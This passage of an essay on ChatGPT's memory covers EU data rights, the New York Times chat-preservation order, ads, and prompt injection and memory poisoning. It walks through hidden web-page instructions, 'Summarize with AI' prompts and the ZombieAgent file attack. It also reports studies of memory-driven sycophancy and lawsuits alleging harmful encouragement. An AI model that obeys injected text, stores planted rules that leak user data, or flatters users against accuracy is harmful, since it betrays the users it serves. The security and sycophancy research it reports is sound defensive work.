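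The researchers also report that 41% of the notes contained health information. Most of these gave only an age, gender or occupation, and they scored only 18% of all notes above "no risk". ChatGPT clearly saves notes about people's health, but these figures don't show how often it overstates a diagnosis.

### Rights over inferences in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over their personal data, whatever controls a company offers. They can ask for a copy of their data, and the company normally has a month to reply. They can have inaccurate data corrected. They can also have data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. There are exceptions, including for data the company must keep by law.

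Under EU law, people's right to see their personal data extends to conclusions drawn about them. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted to see an exam he had failed. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held in his case that personal data includes opinions and assessments of a person, such as the examiner's comments. By that reasoning, the notes "has multiple sclerosis" and "likes Nirvana" are personal data even if the user never said either. In 2022 the court held that the stricter protection for sensitive data covers information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A note that someone attends a multiple sclerosis support group would probably qualify.

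OpenAI can't meet an access request just by pointing to an incomplete summary. If the export file omits memory entries, a user can still ask OpenAI for them, and OpenAI would need a legal reason to refuse.

The right to correction is narrower. The user with the neurologist's letter can show that "has multiple sclerosis" is inaccurate, or at least insist on adding that she is waiting for tests. She would find it much harder to prove that "worries too much about her health" is false, because that is a judgment. Erasure may serve her better for notes like this, since she wouldn't have to show that they are wrong.

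The GDPR also lets people take their data to another service, but only data they have provided. European regulators interpret this as excluding what a company has inferred. A user can therefore demand their chats in a format that a rival's software can read, but can't use this right to get the profile that ChatGPT wrote from those chats.

Other people mentioned in ChatGPT's memory of a user have rights too. For example, a dinner guest who is secretly looking for a new job could ask OpenAI for any notes about her in her host's account. But she would have to suspect that the notes exist, and OpenAI would have to identify her, perhaps from only a first name, without revealing the host's private conversations.

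In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which covers AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the AEPD, organizations that use these systems must ensure from the design stage that people can see, correct and erase what a system's memory holds about them, and activity logs must allow for these rights too. The memory should hold only the minimum the system needs. If the system draws conclusions about people, the information should be up to date and free of contradictions.

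By that standard, storing "every detail of your entire life" in case it becomes useful would be hard to justify. But the AEPD wrote the guidance for organizations and excluded domestic use, so it doesn't settle what OpenAI may store for a private user who wants it to remember everything. According to Mondaq, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has also warned that memory lasting beyond a single task makes unexpected storage and use of personal data more likely.

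In a prominent complaint in March 2025, the campaign group noyb told Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely said a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. The model had made this up rather than retrieved it from information stored about a user. Errors like this are hard to remove from the model weights, but OpenAI can correct or delete a false sentence in ChatGPT's memory once somebody has found it.

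## Who else can reach or alter the memory

Deleting a chat works only if OpenAI is free to destroy its copy. A US court barred the company from doing so for about four and a half months in 2025.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and several other publishers later did the same. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users, and the evidence was in users' chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of that evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). On 13 May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to keep all chat data "that would otherwise be deleted".

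According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers who built on OpenAI's models. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or developers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing anything. If the user with the neurologist's letter had deleted her chat that June, it would have disappeared from her account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy even though she had nothing to do with the lawsuit. That copy would have been in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and appealed, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place, Law360 reported.

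After the two sides reached an agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume deleting chats from 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named, mostly obscure news sites. The agreement set no date for destroying the saved data. OpenAI describes that data as running from April to September 2025. It starts before the order, presumably because chats that users deleted in late April were still within their 30-day deletion window when the order was issued.

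In a July 2026 motion, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting chats even after the order and ask the court to penalize it. Judge Wang had said in February that she had an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied. The motion was undecided in early September, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. An American who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 therefore can't be sure whether OpenAI still has it.

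### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read the chats. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. They later asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted 20 million as a start. In October 2025 OpenAI offered to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 7 November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, because she thought a complete analysis required even the chats that seemed irrelevant.

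Judge Stein upheld Judge Wang's decision in January 2026 and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. By then OpenAI had delivered a version of the chats with 19 billion redactions, close to a thousand per chat, which Judge Wang called unusable. It supplied a more readable version on 22 January. In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

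Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) explains that OpenAI drew the 20 million chats at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. They were not the deleted chats of 2025. OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of ChatGPT copying the publishers' text word for word, according to the company's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. The publishers reply that OpenAI's deletions skewed the sample, which they say contains too few chats in which ChatGPT consulted their websites. Even so, hardly any of the people whose conversations went to the lawyers can have received a copied article.

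Before handing over the chats, OpenAI removed names and other identifying details, and Judge Wang relied on this when she found that users' privacy had enough protection. Removing names works fairly well for a single chat about a spreadsheet, but it would work much less well for the record Altman has in mind. Someone's job, home town, rare illness and daughter's school would together identify them to anyone who knew them, and a lifelong memory would contain thousands of such details.

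### Police requests and other people's lawsuits

OpenAI gives user data to government agencies only under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, according to its policy for police (OpenAI, 2026). It counts requests for account details, such as a name or payment record, separately from requests for content, which includes what users typed or uploaded and the responses they received. Police usually need a search warrant for content.

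The table combines OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 with the newer figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, which cover only the requests it received.

| Period | Account details: requests (led to disclosure) | Content: requests (led to disclosure) | Emergencies: requests (led to disclosure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
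| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half, but they are still rare. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or roughly one for every ten million users. These figures exclude US national security requests, which OpenAI can legally report only in broad ranges. The range for that half-year was 0 to 249.

OpenAI's definition of content doesn't mention memory, though a warrant could presumably ask for it. An investigator would find a summary of someone's life much easier to use than three years of chats, and might trust it too much. Suppose ChatGPT recorded a user's joke as "plans to leave their job in June". In a divorce, their spouse's lawyer could present that as a plan to avoid paying support, and the user would have to find the original chat to prove they were joking.

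Most people are more likely to face a lawsuit like that than a police inquiry. The other side can ask the user for relevant chats or subpoena OpenAI for them. OpenAI (2026) tells lawyers that, "where legally possible and appropriate", it will notify users before it discloses anything in a civil case.

### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

Altman wants the law to protect conversations with AI. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von it was "screwed up" that they lack the protection given to conversations with a human adviser. Creative Collaboration's *Health chatbots could pave the way for 'AI privilege' in court* (2026) also quotes him as writing that talking to an AI should be "like talking to a lawyer or a doctor".

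Lawyers call this protection privilege. In general, a court can't make a client reveal what they told their lawyer to get legal advice. The usual reason is that people get good advice only if they can speak candidly. Alexander Kolodin, an attorney in the Arizona legislature, made this argument for AI. According to News From The States, he said privilege comes from people's need to discuss things they may have done wrong, perhaps without knowing it. People who confide in a chatbot have that need as much as a lawyer's clients do. OpenAI would benefit too, since a privilege might have kept many of the 20 million chats from the publishers.

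*AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, sets out the main objections to a legal privilege for AI chats. Existing privileges protect particular relationships, in which the professional owes duties to the client and has to answer for breaking them. OpenAI has no such relationship with its users. Intimacy alone has never been enough, since courts can order people to produce their diaries. Companies might also run embarrassing documents through a chatbot just to hide them from a court. And it is hard to argue that a judge must not see a chat that the AI company may use for training or advertising.

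These objections are strong against a privilege for everything people say to a chatbot, but weaker against a narrow one for legal or medical questions. Arizona considered a narrow privilege in 2026. The one-sentence rule in the Arizona House of Representatives' *artificial intelligence; privileged communications* (2026) would make a conversation with an AI privileged if the same conversation with a human professional would be. The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). A Senate committee held it on 11 March without voting, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead from 14 June.

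The bill would probably have protected the user who asked ChatGPT about her neurologist's letter. Whether it would have protected the note "has multiple sclerosis", which ChatGPT wrote for itself, is less clear. A Computer History log would have been even harder to fit under the bill, because using a spreadsheet is not a communication with an AI. Altman's forecast depends heavily on this kind of material.

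No legislature appears to have adopted such a privilege, so judges have applied older rules. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' preparatory work covered a defendant's exchanges with a chatbot, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports. The defendant had a lawyer but consulted Anthropic's Claude independently. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, however, courts protected work that people had done with AI while representing themselves.

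### Memory and advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below some answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. If memory and ad personalization are both on, ChatGPT can use the user's memories and recent conversations to pick an ad, according to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

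Advertisers don't see any of this. OpenAI matches ads to users itself, and says advertisers get only totals, such as the number of clicks. It also says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. But a person who clicks on an ad may reveal something just by arriving at the advertiser's website. If OpenAI showed an ad for gluten-free flour mainly to people whose memories mention celiac disease, the seller could reasonably guess why a visitor came.

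Users can turn off ad personalization, or only the use of past chats and memory. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* showed a separate switch for the second option at launch. Either way, ads continue, and the current chat still helps to select them. Users can also delete the data the ad system has collected about them, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days. Temporary chats have no ads. Free plan users can remove ads entirely by accepting fewer messages and losing some features, or by paying for Plus.

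If a user stops the ad system from using past chats and memory but leaves personalization on, memories still seem able to influence ads indirectly. The ad system can use the current chat, "including personalized model responses". For example, if ChatGPT remembers a friend's celiac disease and recommends gluten-free flour for a cake, that recommendation becomes part of the current chat and could lead to an ad for the flour.

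OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, but it doesn't say which memories the system ignores when choosing ads for other conversations. Its help page doesn't rule out that a user's past question about multiple sclerosis could influence an ad beside a chat about shoes.

The rules also vary by place. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which OpenAI asks users before personalizing their ads, and doesn't use memory to choose ads unless they agree. Asking first is better than a switch that people have to find. Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to remember things that don't help the user, such as which brands they nearly bought.

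### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Courts and advertisers at least act within rules that OpenAI knows about. An attacker can get at the memory through the assistant itself.

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as tokens in the context window. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to compare hotels in Lisbon, and one hotel's web page contains a sentence hidden from human visitors that tells AI assistants to recommend that hotel. The model should treat the sentence as part of the page. If it follows the sentence as though the user had written it, the hotel has carried out a prompt injection. Developers train models to resist this, but no method yet stops it reliably.

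Without memory, the damage from a hidden sentence on a web page usually ends with the chat, but memory poisoning makes it last. The sentence might ask the assistant to remember that the user prefers a particular hotel chain. If the assistant saves that, it will read the false preference months later as a fact about the user, without the web page that would show where it came from.

Companies have already tried to alter assistants' memory to promote themselves. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. They counted attempts, so the figures don't show how many succeeded.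 Microsoft said it had added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce some of the behavior people had reported earlier.

In January 2026, the security company Radware published a more dangerous attack on ChatGPT itself, called ZombieAgent. The attacker shared a file containing hidden instructions. When ChatGPT read the file, it saved standing rules to its memory that could make it collect sensitive details in later chats and pass them on. Radware reported the problem to OpenAI in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, two days before Kantrowitz published his interview with Altman. The demonstration showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed.

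The best evidence on success rates comes from laboratory tests. In 2025 Shen Dong and colleagues tested an attack called MINJA on AI agents that save past requests and use them as examples for later ones. The attacker was another user of the same agent and could only send it requests. The false records entered the memory more than 95% of the time, and the attack produced the wrong behavior about 70% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found the attack much less effective when the memory already contained plenty of genuine records, as any real user's would. ChatGPT also keeps each user's memory separate, so an attacker would have to go through a file, an email or a web page. The 70% figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary ChatGPT user, though it does show that models readily act on false records in their memory.

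Even a low success rate can matter if the effect lasts. Suppose an injection works once in a thousand attempts, and a user's assistant meets a thousand of them over several years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A successful attack that plants a false entry in ChatGPT's memory can affect many conversations, rather than just the one it would affect without memory. Someone who has ten chats a day and notices the entry after three months will have had about 900 conversations in which it could have interfered.

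The delay between planting a memory and its use also helps the attacker. When ChatGPT reads the hostile page, it may have no access to anything valuable. By the time it uses the poisoned memory, the user may have connected their email or bank account. The user may also have forgotten the page or deleted the chat in which ChatGPT read it.

Recording the screen gives attackers another way to manipulate the assistant. OpenAI's documentation for Chronicle warned that the feature "increases risk of prompt injection", and that Codex might follow malicious instructions on a site the user was browsing. Ordinarily, the assistant reads a page only when the user provides it or sends the assistant looking for one, but Chronicle could pick up any page on the screen. Computer History no longer takes pictures, but it still reads on-screen text, so the same danger probably applies. The OECD's monitor of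 AI incidents lists Computer History as a hazard, with no actual harm reported, in a machine-written entry titled *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns*.

### One complete record

The more a memory contains, the more a thief gains from a single break-in. People's records are now scattered, with their illnesses recorded on a clinic's computers and their debts on a bank's. A complete memory would hold both, together with the private messages that explain them. It would also contain what a fraudster needs to impersonate the user convincingly, such as how they write to their mother and which bills they are expecting. The thief wouldn't have to read it all, because anyone who got into the account could ask the assistant what the user would most want to keep private.

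One way to reduce these risks is to keep the record on the user's own device, which could easily hold a lifetime of text. A thief would then have to break into millions of laptops to get as much as a single breach of OpenAI could expose, and OpenAI would have no copy to give a court. But police and opposing lawyers can still demand the laptop, and other programs may be able to read the files if they are unencrypted, as Computer History's summaries are. The strongest models also run in data centers, so parts of the record have to leave the device whenever one of those models uses it.

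Ordinary encryption protects data on a stolen disk, but not from the company that holds the key, and the text must be decrypted before the model can use it. Some newer systems process data inside a sealed part of a chip (a trusted execution environment), so the provider can run the model without seeing the conversation. The International Center for Law & Economics considers this a more immediate safeguard than a new legal privilege. It thinks this could also strengthen the case for a privilege, because the provider could no longer read the conversations it wanted to keep from the courts. The protection is still incomplete, because information that leaves the sealed area for lasting memory, outside tools or human safety review may become readable again, and a company could later weaken the design.

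Deleting data after a set time is the simplest protection, because nobody can then steal or subpoena it. Chronicle's six-hour limit on screenshots worked this way. But a court can suspend a deletion schedule, as Judge Wang did, and any summary made before the deletion remains. This is also the only protection incompatible with Altman's forecast, since a memory could be sealed and encrypted and still be infinite, but not if it deleted old material.

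None of these measures does much against memory poisoning. The hidden sentence on the hotel's page reaches the memory through the assistant, which needs to read and write there to be useful. To stop it, the system would have to record where each memory came from and ask the user before saving anything from someone else's text. An assistant that reads everything all day would have to ask very often.

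## How memory changes what the assistant says to its user

A memory can distort an assistant's answers even if it is accurate and no attacker has tampered with it. Suppose an accountant asks ChatGPT whether his plan for a café is sound. The plan needs 150 customers a day from the first month. Without memory, the context window holds only the plan, and ChatGPT tells him that 150 is optimistic for a new café. With memory, the window also holds notes that he has $40,000 in savings, has wanted to run a café since he was a boy, and thinks his family has never believed in him.

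The note about his savings ought to change the answer. If the café lost $8,000 a month at first, his savings would last five months, so ChatGPT could suggest starting with a market stall. Changing a model's answers according to what the system has stored about the user is called personalization, and here it fits the answer to his needs.

The note about his dream is harder to use well. It is relevant to what he should do, because someone who loves the work may reasonably accept a lower income than an investor would, but it isn't evidence that 150 people will come. If ChatGPT now calls the same number realistic, it is showing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. The tone and recommendation can reasonably differ between the two answers, but the estimate of customers should stay the same.

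### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has acknowledged that memory can make this worse. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, reproduced in a post on its developer forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

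OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account on 2 May. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the café example, ratings could favor encouragement because the accountant can rate an encouraging answer as soon as he reads it, but he won't learn whether it was right until months after he signs the lease.

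The update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI wrote that in some cases memory "contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but that it had no evidence of a broad increase in sycophancy. It gave no figures or examples. The lack of evidence was weak reassurance at the time, because OpenAI also admitted that its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases.

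### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of memory using real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions each. A language model then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile.

Next, they gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person behaved badly in all ten. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done something wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a student's memory profile.

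| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

In three of the five models, a short profile of the user increased sycophancy far more than the conversations it came from. This is worrying because the profile is the closest match to ChatGPT's memory. But the researchers paired each profile with an instruction to personalize the answer, and they suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. Some of the increase in sycophancy was unrelated to the user. When the researchers filled the context window with machine-written conversations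 about unrelated subjects, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain US political issues, and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having the conversations in the context window made no difference on average. But when the model could infer a student's politics, its explanations moved towards them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

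The study couldn't test ChatGPT's own memory, which outside researchers can't access through OpenAI's developer interface. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human raters about 82% of the time. The answers also had to fit in 75 words, which leaves little room to be both kind and critical. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change, which suggests that developers can train a model to resist this effect.

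### When personal details make a model more critical

A larger experiment partly contradicts these results. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short descriptions of invented users, with details such as age, education and personality. They distinguished a model's emotional behavior, such as how warmly it validates the user, from whether it gives way on the substance. The word "sycophancy" is often used for both.

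For 250 requests for personal advice, another model compared an answer written with a description of the user against one written without it. The personalized answer was more validating 66% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time, but it was more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27% of the time. The models used the personal details to question that view. If the accountant asked how to reach 150 customers a day, he might be asked whether he really wants a café or just wants to stop being an accountant.

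When Kelley and Riedl used dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, the descriptions made answers warmer but didn't consistently change whom the models blamed. The results most likely differ because Kelley and Riedl never told the models what to do with the description, whereas the students' profiles came with a request to personalize. The descriptions also consisted of random traits, while a profile drawn from two weeks of someone's conversations contains much more information about what they want to hear. If the request to personalize is the main cause, OpenAI could reduce the problem by changing a few sentences in the text it adds to each chat.

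Personal details did more harm in debates. When the user said only that they strongly disagreed, the answer written with a description was more open to the user's view than the one written without it 73% of the time. In ten-round arguments, a description alone made no significant difference to how often the model gave up its position, but the model gave up significantly more often when the other side argued from personal experience. So the accountant would probably get a franker answer by asking for advice than by saying that the plan will work and telling ChatGPT about his grandmother's café whenever it objects.

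### What the notes leave out

The experiments so far gave the model a finished profile. In practice, a memory system has to write the profile, and it can introduce the bias in doing so. Suppose the accountant says in March that 150 customers a day is realistic, and ChatGPT explains why it isn't. If the system saves only "believes 150 customers a day is realistic", in June the model will be given his opinion without the objection.

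Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found that commercial memory systems can lead a model to repeat a user's mistakes. The researchers work for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and morals, they had language models write a conversation in which a user expresses a plausible mistake. They then asked the question again in a new chat and measured how often a model that had answered correctly on its own switched to the user's wrong answer.

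On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. When it had only notes from a memory system, it switched 18% of the time with Zep, 34% with MemOS and 41% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller in science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 went from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. Part of the gap may exist because the moral questions had only two possible answers, so any mistake agreed with the user. A café plan is probably closer to the moral questions, since it has no textbook answer.

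The systems differed in what they kept. With Zep's notes, the rate fell from 25% to 16% when the assistant in the earlier chat had criticized the user's mistake instead of supporting it. With Mem0's notes, it hardly changed, because they recorded mainly what the user had said. The researchers then replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of similar length that covered both sides of the conversation, and the rate on moral questions fell from 41% to 13%. The summaries also did slightly better than the notes on a separate test of factual recall. The users and conversations were all artificial, and human raters found many of the scientific conversations only partly realistic. Still, the results with summaries are good evidence that memory need not have this effect.

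Notes can also make a claim sound more certain than the user did. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two assistants that decide what to write down, with 16 models. In 39% of runs the assistant recorded a claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25% it dropped the attribution to the user. "He thinks he can get 150 customers a day" might become "The café will serve 150 customers a day." In one test, a user said throwing things away is never right. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the assistant told the client to catalog and keep everything.

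Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68% of runs when the assistant had saved it and in 36% when it had not. Saving the claim probably didn't cause all of this difference, because an assistant may tend to save claims it would have relied on anyway. But the gap only narrowed from 32 to 28 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task, so saving the claim very likely has some effect.

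The newest models failed far less often. With Hermes-Agent, the average failure rate fell from 71% for GPT-5.5 to 15% for GPT-6 Sol. But for the latest models from four developers, failure was 2.4 times as common after the assistant had saved the claim (41% against 17%). As models get better at disagreeing during a conversation, more of the remaining failures come from what they saved earlier.

### Correcting the record

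If the accountant changes his mind, it matters a lot when he says so. In the study by Bensal and colleagues, users who accepted the assistant's correction in the original conversation largely prevented the problem. With Mem0, its rate on moral questions was 7%, compared with 42% for users who did not accept the correction. Mao and colleagues had users take back a claim after the assistant might already have saved it. With Hermes-Agent, this lowered the failure rate on related questions only from 36% to 34%. Asking the assistant to correct or delete the note lowered the rate to 30%, about the same as when the assistant had saved nothing. The accountant should therefore have the note corrected or deleted, not just mention in a chat that he was too optimistic.

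Developers could also tell the model to be wary of what it has stored. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *MemSyco-Bench*. When a stored preference conflicted with evidence and the model could read the full conversations, a reminder to use memory only when appropriate raised accuracy by almost 32 points. But the same reminder cut the score for useful personalization by 13 to 21 points, so a model warned this way may also ignore memories it should use.

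Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points, with the largest drop on questions where the model was supposed to use a valid preference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the follow-up entrenched answers that memory had already shaped. It may also just have made a fairly cheap model abandon correct answers, which researchers had seen long before chatbots had memory.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions that called for an objective answer, with the user's beliefs in memory. The median model failed on 97% of them. The researchers had used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. It does show that such combinations are easy to find and that they cause failures in models from many companies.

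*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without memory on 1,700 questions. Adding memory cut their overall scores by 26% to 61%. Most of the questions tested whether answers became repetitive or brought up true facts where they didn't belong. Only about a quarter tested sycophancy, where results were also poor. On questions that contained a false statement related to the user's interests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89 out of 100 without memory and between 56 and 62 with it. Hu and colleagues found that models gave stored memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after allowing for length. Simple retrieval of old messages did less harm overall than more elaborate systems. On the questions with false statements, it had a clear advantage with two Qwen models but little or none with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

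None of these studies followed real people who acted on the advice. They do establish fairly well that stored opinions can influence a model's answers, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model, the contents of the notes and the instructions that come with them.

### How close people get to a chatbot

People don't always want a frank answer. Altman told Kantrowitz that people like it when a chatbot knows them well and treats them with warmth and support, and that he was surprised how many want to form a bond with one. According to Kantrowitz, Altman plans to give users plenty of leeway in how close they get. Altman also said ChatGPT would not press people into exclusive relationships with it, though he was convinced some competitors' products would.

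Ruling out exclusivity is a fairly weak safeguard. Someone could keep their marriage and friendships and still take a business plan only to a chatbot, because it is always available and remembers the whole story. Giving users wide choice over how close they get to a chatbot also assumes that they can tell when they have gone too far. Kantrowitz finds the incentives unnerving, because a company usually earns more when people spend more time with its product.

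Two months earlier, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that people have "a deep and pretty trusting relationship with ChatGPT" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). He attributed this to ChatGPT at least trying to give the best answer, whereas a search engine sells space above its results. According to the episode's description, accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover. A sycophantic memory would be a good example, because the accountant would hear his own hopes of opening a café repeated by a source he trusts, even though nobody at OpenAI had decided that he should open one.

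People may also prefer answers that are bad for them. In 2025 experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more.

The best-known study of dependence on chatbots is a trial that MIT and OpenAI published in March 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked, every day for four weeks. People who spent more time with it were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialized less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. People assigned to talk about personal matters were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent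 than those who could talk about anything, so confiding in a chatbot does not necessarily lead to relying on it.

In a companion study, OpenAI analyzed more than three million conversations and found that emotional use was rare and concentrated among a small group of heavy users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, or around 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

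Neither study compared people whose assistant had memory with people whose assistant didn't. Memory could plausibly deepen attachment, since being remembered is a large part of what makes something feel like a relationship, but these results can't show that it does.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm

Several families say that attachment to ChatGPT led to a death. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the Raines allege that the company designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through features including memory, sycophancy and humanlike expressions of empathy. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning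 to his family.

The complaint also faults OpenAI for not using what it knew about Adam to protect him, even though it used that information to keep him talking. It alleges that the system had recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his main lifeline, and that OpenAI's automated checks had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

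OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 response, it said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had got around the safeguards and broken the terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. OpenAI argued that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

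Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three come from people who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions or caused them other psychological harm. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic, and gave it lasting memory to keep people engaged. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people towards real-world support.

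By the end of 2025 none of these cases had gone to trial, and no court had found that ChatGPT, or its memory in particular, caused a death. Memory's contribution would be hard to isolate. Even without a memory feature, a model can read everything a user has typed in the current chat, which can run to hundreds of messages. OpenAI had also found GPT-4o to be excessively agreeable after its April update. But the families may not need to separate these causes if they can persuade a court that the whole product was defective.

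### Remembering a warning sign

The Raines' second allegation is also the best argument for memory, because an assistant can't respond to warning signs from a chat it can't remember. Suppose the accountant mentions in one chat that he has barely slept for a week, feels certain the café can't fail, and is about to borrow against his house. The next day he opens a new chat and asks for help with a loan application, which is a routine request on its own. An assistant that remembered the first chat could ask how he has been sleeping and suggest that he wait a week and talk to someone he trusts before he signs.

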